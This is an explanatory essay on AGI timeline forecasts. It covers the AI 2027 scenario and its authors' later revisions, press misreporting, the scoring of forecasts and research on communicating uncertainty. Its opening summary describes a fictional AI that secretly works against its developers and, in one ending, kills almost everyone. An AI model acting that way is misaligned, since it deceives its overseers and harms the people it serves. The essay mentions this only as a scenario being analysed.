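Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, which published a sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, a superforecaster, and the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

In the story, AI agents get steadily better at coding during 2025 and 2026. By early 2027 they have almost automated it, and China steals the leading American company's model. Each generation of AI then speeds up research on the next, and by the end of the year AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. When researchers find signs that the AI is working against them, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other they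 slow down for a few months and probably succeed in making the AI safe.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that a concrete story gives people something specific to dispute and feels more real than an abstract argument. To write one, the AI 2027 team had to include details it thought individually unlikely, such as a particular set of goals for the AI that Lifland remembered giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Treated as a single prediction, the whole story will therefore almost certainly be wrong.

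When the authors started writing, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027, the year in the title. By publication it was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because moving the events would have meant a lot of rewriting. A footnote on the front page said that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that AI would probably develop more slowly but that nobody should rule this pace out.

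### Yudkowsky's objection to the title

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the title was a mistake. He said the authors were "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for a short-term gain, at the expense of people who were being more cooperative. He had long told people to stop exchanging timelines, which he compared to astrological signs.

One of the authors replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have chosen another title if he had complained before publication. "What Superintelligence Looks Like" had been a candidate. Another participant argued that people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, so that others can respond with suitable urgency and events can prove the forecasters wrong. A third thought the title would make little difference, because few people will hold it against the authors if AI in late 2027 is clearly not an ordinary technology,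 and if AI still looks ordinary then, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped them.

Refusing to name a year doesn't fully protect a speaker's credibility. One critic pointed out that Yudkowsky had made a bet about 2030, had tweeted that children might not live to see kindergarten, and had argued far more against late dates than against early ones. Listeners can reasonably infer that he expects disaster soon. They may then hold him to a date, though he can truthfully reply that he never gave one.

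Lifland's account of the reception partly supports both sides. The scenario got about as much attention as he had expected only in a very good case. Its title made people focus on dates more than the team had anticipated. Lifland was glad that many readers came to think AGI could arrive soon, which was part of the message, but some fixated on 2027 exactly or were annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median. Yudkowsky was right that the title would tie the authors to a year. They will learn how much this hurts their credibility only if 2027 passes without anything like the events they described.

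### The revisions of 2025

The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
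| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 mainly because Lifland and another forecaster convinced him that even after AI scored highly on benchmarks, there would be gaps to close before it could do real research. That summer, outside critics found errors in the team's calculations, which they could do only because the team had published them with the scenario. Lifland corrected the errors and moved his own forecast later, also taking into account a METR trial in which programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

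These changes are small compared with his earlier ones. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, which suggests a median of around 2070. By the end of 2020 his median was about 2030.

### What newspapers made of them

In January 2026, several newspapers, including the Guardian, the Independent and the Washington Post, reported that Kokotajlo and his coauthors had pushed back the forecast in *AI 2027*. The newspapers compared the old mode, or most likely year, of 2027 with new medians. The median usually falls later than the mode, so the comparison exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three years. According to Lifland, the most likely year had moved only to 2028 or 2029.

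Some articles made the change look even larger by attributing Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. The team had just released a new forecasting model, and its website showed results from Lifland's settings by default. Other articles implied that the authors had been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a correction but also admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

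In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034, a mistake that had already been corrected. By then, Kokotajlo had moved his median closer again.

### The return to earlier dates

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the forecasts earlier. It focused on a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

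They had two main reasons. Kokotajlo estimated from measurements that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. He had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Unlike the first reason, this was a judgement that another forecaster could easily have made differently.

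In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that relies less on that judgement. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which staff surveys at Anthropic suggested, the same calculation gives November 2027.

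Kokotajlo was struck that this method, the older one based on task length and a third based on company revenue all gave him nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing beliefs.

The largest change came in November. On 30 September, Kokotajlo (2026) had told a Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that AI companies had about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them agreed on the forecast, including those who had previously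 expected a later date than Kokotajlo did.

They changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. These figures imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and said that their modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

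Since August, the team's forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The assumption is reasonable, because a forecaster who studies technology can't know what Congress will do, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If governments restrict AI research in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, the forecasters can say that their assumption failed, and critics can say that none would have appeared anyway.

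### How the scenario compares with events

The scenario included so many dated details that its authors could start checking it long before 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared each measure's actual rate of progress with its rate in the scenario. The table gives some of the results, with a later revenue figure from Todd.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
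|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading American company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

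Overall, the team concluded in February 2026 that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the change would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and finish in mid-2029. The team thought it would come about half a year to a year later than that, because it expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

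The 65% figure depends on how the team averaged the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within each category first and then across categories. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. One comparison also depended on which version of the team's graph was used, because the published one contained an error. AI's progress on long coding tasks was 66% of the pace predicted in the faulty graph and 104% of the pace predicted in the corrected one.

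The team graded its own work, although it chose the less flattering average. One reader asked how the team could score the prediction about the leading company's lead without saying which company was leading. Another critic had argued in 2025 that the scenario deserved little praise for its predictions about mid-2025, because the team had made them only a few months earlier. The team also noted that some of the descriptions it marked as correct had already been true at publication.

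In the August 2026 update, the estimate rose to 70–90% of the predicted pace. The biggest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, and the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects on schedule. These misses fit Nardo's view that forecasters can predict technology better than politics. On technology, Todd judged *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of its time, even though its authors had considered its timeline faster than their median forecasts.

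### How much trust a miss should cost

Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. Reliable forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 50% chance happen half the time, and events they give a 95% chance happen 95% of the time. The events that alarmists predict happen only 10% of the time, whatever probability they give.

If the forecaster said 50% and the event didn't happen, the reader can imagine 100 reliable forecasters and 100 alarmists making the same prediction. Fifty of the reliable forecasters and 90 of the alarmists would have missed, so the reader's trust should fall from 50% to 36% (50 of 140). If the forecaster had said 95%, only five reliable forecasters would have missed, along with the same 90 alarmists, and trust should fall to 5% (5 of 95).

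| Probability the forecaster gave | Trust if the event doesn't happen | Trust if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 67% |
| 50% | 36% | 83% |
| 95% | 5% | 90% |

A confident forecaster gains only a little more trust from being right than one who said 50%, and loses far more from being wrong. But repeated misses should also reduce trust in the forecaster who says 50%, to 24% after a second independent miss.

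In early 2026 Lifland said that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, a reader who judges him on that forecast should hardly trust him less. A reader who took the title *AI 2027* to mean that AGI was almost certain in 2027 would lower their trust from 50% to 5%. The forecast of November 2026 has also made 2027 more important for the whole team's credibility. If "probably" means 60%, a year without a superhuman AI researcher should reduce trust to 31%, unless someone has deliberately slowed AI down.

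From late 2022 to January 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, and people will be able to score that forecast when 2027 ends, even though he has since revised it. They will also be able to consider how much progress AI has made, as well as whether AGI arrived. If AI in early 2028 can do most of a researcher's job, the forecast will have been nearly right, while a long period without progress would be strong evidence against the reasoning behind it. The calculation above counts both outcomes as equally wrong.

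Readers may also blame a failed forecast on people who never endorsed it. Surprising forecasts spread further than moderate ones, so someone who follows AI casually will mostly hear the earliest dates. One participant in a discussion of short timelines thought outsiders could easily mistake 2027 to 2029 for the usual view among safety researchers, many of whom expected AGI later. Those researchers could lose the public's trust if 2027 passes without AGI.

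### Predictions that came too early and too late

Many famous predictions about AI came too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most publicized, five of which had been resolved by September 2026. The only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was wrong that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk was wrong that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site also counts as misses Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code that year.

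Five predictions are too few to support a general rule, especially when the site chose them for being attention-grabbing. Some also came true late. Kokotajlo told the Senate in September 2026 that AI was writing almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Todd found that people who took company leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well. An error of up to a year matters little to someone preparing for the 2030s but a lot to an official deciding what to do this year.

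Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that AGI could arrive by 2027 is still open. In June 2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* judged AI revenue to be well behind his projection, partly because recent reports put Anthropic's at $19–20 billion a year. According to Todd, that figure had reached around $65 billion by September, which shows that grades given before a deadline can go out of date as quickly as forecasts.

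Todd scored forecasts for the previous 18 months and found that most other forecasters had made the opposite mistake. The forecasts in the table come from Todd, other members of a forecasting panel, and a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
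| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

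Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on both tests, but still far underestimated it. On mathematics, Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The calculation about trust applies to sceptical forecasts too. A reader might think it equally likely that Todd is reliable and that events Todd rates at 7% happen half the time. After one such event happens, the reader's trust in Todd should fall from 50% to 12%.

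By scoring the forecasts, Todd also found two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but many of the forecasts assumed that progress would slow halfway back to the older trend. Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% doubles a model's score, so an equal improvement may take another model from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

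Forecasters did better on some other questions. Most, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey from the start of 2025 and found that the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, though too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the best score was 81%. Fast progress on tests also doesn't by itself show that AGI will arrive early.

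Even when forecasters publish their scores, their records can be hard to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That 48% success rate would be excellent if everyone else had thought the predictions absurd, but poor if they were safe. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports its author's earlier forecast, which gave an 80% chance that AI would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished such a game in about 50 hours. That single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because a forecaster who gives 80% should be wrong one time in five.

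### Have safety advocates already cried wolf?

Critics often say that AI safety advocates have lost credibility by predicting disasters that didn't happen. In late 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said there was a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world hadn't ended. In an essay published soon afterwards, a writer who shares the advocates' concerns searched for the failed predictions.

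None of the accusations the writer examined cited a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. Many cited demands for regulation, such as the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. That letter gave no date for a disaster, and a person can ask for precautions against an unlikely danger. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might arrive in five to 20 years, but critics can't call that a false alarm until 2043. The writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions that had failed, and received none that qualified.

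The search did find some behaviour that makes the accusation easier to believe. A 2023 report from The Future Society, a policy group, classed models trained with more than a certain amount of computation as a potential existential risk, and existing models had already passed that level. Someone also claimed that the protest group StopAI had once said any model above that level might cause extinction, then removed the statement from its website, though the writer couldn't confirm this. Yudkowsky is open to a different criticism. He says that AI could improve itself into something uncontrollable at almost any point, so a year in which this doesn't happen can't disprove his claim.

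Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request on Twitter, and most of the writer's followers were already interested in AI safety, so the search could easily have missed something. The standard was also strict, since a listener who remembers a frightening headline may feel misled even if the person behind it never gave a date. One reader of the essay named a popular social media account that regularly exaggerates AI research. The writer agreed that the account was sensationalist but didn't count this as crying wolf. The essay also came out before *AI 2027* drew public attention to a specific year.

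The writer accepted that if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the advocates cried wolf.

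## Giving probabilities instead of a single year

Listeners tend to treat a named year as a deadline, so a forecaster's reputation can depend on which year they name. Giving probabilities avoids picking one year but may make the forecaster sound evasive. Psychologists have tested whether people trust a speaker less for admitting uncertainty, though their experiments were about vaccines, weather and official statistics, not AGI.

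### One forecast, three different years

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster thinks the wait for AGI follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 years and a sigma of 0.8, meaning that the natural logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. The distribution of the wait has a long right tail, as most AI timelines do. Its mode is 5 × e^(−0.8²), or about 2.6 years, and its mean is 5 × e^(0.8²/2), or about 6.9 years.

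| Summary | Wait | Date | Chance that AGI has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.6 years | August 2029 | 21% |
| Median | 5 years | Start of 2032 | 50% |
| Mean | 6.9 years | November 2033 | 66% |

The forecaster could honestly answer "2029" (the mode), "2032" (the median) or "2033" (the mean). If listeners treat the answer as a deadline, the forecaster has a 79% chance of looking wrong after naming the mode, 50% after the median and 34% after the mean. AGI is also unlikely to arrive in any given year, with only a 14% chance even for the twelve months centred on the mode.

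Another problem with the mean wait is that it becomes infinite if the forecaster gives even a 1% chance that AGI never arrives, while the median moves by less than three weeks.

The chance that AGI arrives within t years is Φ(ln(t/5)/0.8), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. This gives 13% within two years, 50% within five and 81% within ten. These three probabilities are more useful to an official than any of the three years, because they show that AGI could come before the next budget but could also take more than a decade.

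Real forecasts can be even more spread out. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he put the chance of such AI arriving by then at only 27%. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to sometime after 2050.

### How people read words like "likely"

A speaker can avoid numbers by saying that AGI is "likely" within ten years, but listeners take such words to mean very different probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to solve this problem by defining these terms in its reports. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

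In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities the IPCC's authors had meant in 13 sentences. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Some of these sentences contained double negatives, which may have added to the confusion. Letting people look up the IPCC's definitions helped only a little. Putting the numbers next to the words helped more, cutting the share of answers outside the intended range from 53% to 41%.

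*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) described a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the probability terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, the share who understood the terms correctly rose from 27% to 40% when the numbers appeared beside the words. One IPCC author told them he saw no need for a change because none of the policymakers from 195 countries had seriously objected. But people who misread a word usually don't realize it, so they have no reason to object.

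If people read AGI forecasts the same way, and a forecaster calls AGI "very unlikely" before 2029 and "very likely" before 2045, readers will think AGI before 2029 is more probable than the forecaster meant, and AGI before 2045 less probable. Budescu and colleagues also advised authors to define the event precisely, because readers who agree on a probability may have different events in mind. This is more likely with AGI than with a heat wave, because definitions of AGI vary far more.

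### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw a figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

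Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. The range hardly changed trust in the people who had produced the figure, but the verbal statement lowered it by 0.21. People's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

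A wide range did little harm to trust if it came with a central estimate. In one experiment, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and trusted the figure about as much as those who saw no range. When the text gave only the range, trust fell by about a third of a standard deviation. Van der Bles and colleagues then tested a range in a live BBC News article about unemployment and found no significant loss of trust in the figure or the statisticians among 1,531 readers.

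*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* confirmed that people trusted information less after a vague statement than after a range. It recommends avoiding phrases such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure". So an AGI forecaster who says "nobody really knows" probably loses more trust than one who says "2032, but it could be anywhere from 2028 to 2041".

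These studies concerned facts about the present or past, not forecasts, and people may expect experts to know such facts. But other research also suggests that communicating uncertainty reduces trust only slightly. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies, 23 of which had individually found no effect, and found no overall effect on trust in the source.

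The reason for the uncertainty matters too. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge made a source slightly more credible (0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (−0.12). AGI forecasters face both kinds of uncertainty, because the evidence is incomplete and well-informed people draw opposite conclusions from it. Listeners will soon hear from other experts even if a speaker hides the disagreement and gives only their own range.

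### When the forecast turns out wrong

Giving a range may protect a forecaster later. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, tested this in December 2020 with 2,165 people in Britain, who read about a hypothetical Covid vaccine. Some saw a single estimate of its effectiveness or side effects, and others saw the same estimate with a confidence interval. The interval didn't make people less willing to have the vaccine.

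Later in the survey, everyone learned that the vaccine had performed worse than the original estimate, at the bad end of the interval. People who had seen an interval for its effectiveness were then more willing to have the vaccine than people who had seen only the estimate. The difference was similar for an interval for side effects, but not quite statistically significant. The interval mostly didn't change how safe or effective people thought the vaccine was, but it made them more likely to say they had expected the result.

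Two other experiments had similar results. In one by Batteux and colleagues, described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a vaccine again proved less effective than a government representative had said. Trust fell less if the representative had originally admitted uncertainty. In the other, Dries, McDowell and colleagues told 800 people that a health authority had found no link between a new vaccine and heart inflammation, then told them that this was no longer true. Explaining the uncertainty at the start helped to maintain trust when the evidence changed, according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024).

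A range would probably protect an AGI forecaster's credibility less than it did in the vaccine survey, where participants got the bad news only a few questions after seeing the range. People who hear an AGI forecast would have to remember its range for years, and many would hear only a headline that left it out.

### Do probabilities improve decisions?

Probabilities seem to help people make better decisions about the weather. Stedtnitz and colleagues summarise a 2012 paper by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, which found that people who knew how uncertain a forecast was took more necessary precautions and fewer unnecessary ones. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes three experiments using a version of the road-salting game from earlier. Treating the roads cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $6,000, so students should have treated the roads whenever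 the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

In the first experiment, all 304 students saw a predicted temperature. Some also saw the probability of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and some saw advice on what to do. The table covers the students who started with the more accurate forecasts. It shows how much worse their average decision was than the best possible one, and their trust in the forecasts on a scale from 1 to 5.

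| What students saw | Average loss per decision | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 |

When LeClerc doubled the typical forecast error, students who were given probabilities still made better decisions than students who weren't. But this advantage disappeared among students who saw the less accurate forecasts first. These students also trusted the later, better forecasts less than did students who saw the better forecasts first. Probabilities may therefore do little to help a forecaster whose first predictions are badly wrong.

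The results were worse for low probabilities. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw a percentage wrongly left the roads untreated 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only the temperature. Many apparently thought a 20% chance was too low to act on. But at 20%, treating the roads saved only $200 on average, so the result doesn't show that people would ignore a 20% chance of something terrible.

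In the third experiment, 178 students saw either the temperature alone or the temperature with a probability and advice. Those who saw all three made better decisions overall, but when the probability was low, they still left the roads untreated in more than half of the cases where they should have treated them.

### What gets lost in a headline

The table shows four ways to present the example forecast. The later dates in the third row are chosen only to illustrate the format.

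| Format | Example | Likely headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median with an interval | Even odds by the start of 2032, and an 80% chance of arrival between October 2028 and December 2040 | "AGI by 2032" |
| Chance by a date | 13% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031, 81% by the end of 2036 | "AGI could arrive by 2028" |
| Several scenarios | One story with AGI in 2029, one in 2032 and one in 2041 | "AGI in 2029, experts warn" |
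| Conditional forecast | Even odds by the start of 2032 if nobody deliberately slows AI down | "AGI by 2032" |

A median with an interval is compact, and experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people will trust it. But if a journalist drops the interval, readers see only a deadline, and the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive later. Some forecasters suggest giving the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile, as American universities do for the test scores of students they admit. In a discussion of this idea, one reader doubted that most people would follow three numbers. Another suggestion was to say that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That sentence gives an early and a late date and is short enough to quote, though "probably" has the same problem as the IPCC's words for probability.

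The chance of AGI by a given date is the easiest forecast to shorten without distortion, because "13% chance of AGI by the end of 2028" fits in a headline. If an editor removes the number, though, the same forecast could become either "AGI could arrive by 2028" or "AGI unlikely by 2028". The date also needs to be exact, because in this example the chance is 2% if "by 2028" means before the year starts and 13% if it means before the year ends. For American officials, a forecaster could give the chance for each presidential term. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 implied a 28% chance during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

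Scenarios help people imagine what might happen, but they tend to show AGI arriving too early, because a step-by-step story usually leaves out unexpected delays. Given several scenarios, journalists are also likely to choose the most dramatic one and omit its probability. Even a single scenario can mislead them, as when newspapers covering *AI 2027* confused the mode and the median of its forecast.

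A conditional forecast separates a prediction about technology from one about politics. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2032 if nobody slows it down and 10% if governments do, and thinks there is a 30% chance that they will. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. An official who quotes the 50% without its condition will overstate the forecaster's overall estimate by 12 percentage points.

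### The dispute over hedging

Some safety advocates think careful language can't produce urgent action. In an online discussion, one argued that hedged statements suit people who already follow AI safety, but that politicians respond to the more forceful language of ordinary politics. The advocate thought overconfidence damages credibility mainly among technical experts, and that these experts now matter less than the public and legislators. The advocate therefore concluded that short public messages should sound confident, and that anyone who wants the details can read further.

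Another participant replied that people will sometimes accuse safety advocates of crying wolf whatever they do, but the accusation is harder to use against someone who admitted uncertainty. Journalists have made this accusation too, so technical experts aren't the only ones who notice overconfidence. An opponent of regulation can also make it by quoting a single failed prediction that named a date.

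Some evidence suggests that uncertainty discourages action. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports trials in Norway and the United States about wearing glasses to protect against Covid. Participants were less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge in cases if they learned how uncertain the evidence was. But that uncertainty was about whether the precaution worked. Someone can be unsure when AGI will arrive and still be confident that governments should test new models before release.

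Much of the disagreement goes away if speakers are uncertain about the date but definite about what to do. "It might come by 2028, nobody is ready, and companies should have to test their models now" is as forceful as most political speech. Advocates of confident language are right to object to vague hedging, which lowered trust in nearly every experiment that tested it, but the evidence gives them much less reason to avoid numerical probabilities.

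### Can a 20% chance by 2028 justify action?

Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger probably won't happen. But applying the rule to a 20% chance of AGI also requires an estimate of how likely AGI would be to cause a disaster.

Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A precaution that removed a quarter of the danger would reduce the expected harm by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.5% of the harm the disaster would cause. If AGI were certain to arrive by then, the reduction would be 2.5%.

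| Cost of the precaution, as a share of the disaster's cost | Worthwhile at a 20% chance of AGI? | Worthwhile if AGI is certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5% to 2.5% | No | Yes |
| Above 2.5% | No | No |

Raising the probability of AGI by 2028 from 20% to 100% makes a precaution at most five times as valuable. A confident date changes the answer only for measures in the middle row, so exaggerating doesn't strengthen the argument for cheaper ones, though it may still win their advocates attention. The calculation also leaves out AGI that arrives after 2028. Counting it would strengthen the case for any precaution that lasts, such as a trained inspectorate.

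An official can reasonably wait for better evidence before starting on a measure that takes a month to introduce. But if the measure takes two years, an official who waits until the end of 2028 will have nothing ready in the 20% of cases where AGI has arrived by then.

The same 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is a poor reason to abandon slower work. A project that would produce results at the end of 2028, and would be useless after AGI, keeps 80% of its expected value. In the lognormal example, a project that takes five years keeps half. Switching from it to a quicker project makes sense only if the quicker one is worth more than half of the original's full value, and some of the hurried projects Holly Elmore complained about may not have been.

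## Whether hearing that AGI is near makes people support regulation

Many people who announce that AGI is near hope that voters will respond by demanding rules for AI developers. Two political scientists tested part of this idea by giving people different dates for the arrival of job-replacing AI. The dates made almost no difference to the policies people supported.

### An experiment with three dates

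Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 for *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (The Journal of Politics, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The predicted arrival year of this "transformative AI" was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group, the control, got no timeline.

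Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on policies including universal basic income (regular payments to everyone), limits on automation, and funding for job retraining.

Earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about job loss or more supportive of these policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more worried about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. All three texts described experts predicting widespread job losses, so that prediction, rather than the dates, may have caused the extra worry.

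UC Merced's later summary, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, and that only the 2060 text significantly increased worry. The first statement doesn't fit the abstract of Menon and Zhang's article, which reports no general effect of shorter timelines. The second doesn't mean that the 2060 text worried people more than the 2026 text did. Each group had about 610 people. If every text raised worry by a tenth of a standard deviation, each group would have only about a 40% chance of differing significantly from the control group, so one significant result out of three would be unsurprising.

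The experiment could also easily have missed a shift of two or three percentage points in support for a policy, though it would probably have detected a large one. If half of each group supported a policy, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 5.6 percentage points.

### Why an early date might not change minds

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near events concretely. By this reasoning, people should think of job losses in 2060 as a general social trend, but job losses in 2026 should make them think of specific problems such as a missed rent payment. The earlier date should therefore cause more worry and more demand for help.

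The theory may be weaker than this suggests. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood noted in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* that researchers had not yet measured the theory's basic effects precisely in large samples. Psychologists often test it by comparing tomorrow with next year. By that standard, 2026 was already distant in March 2024, and an announcement that AGI is two years away may not feel near either.

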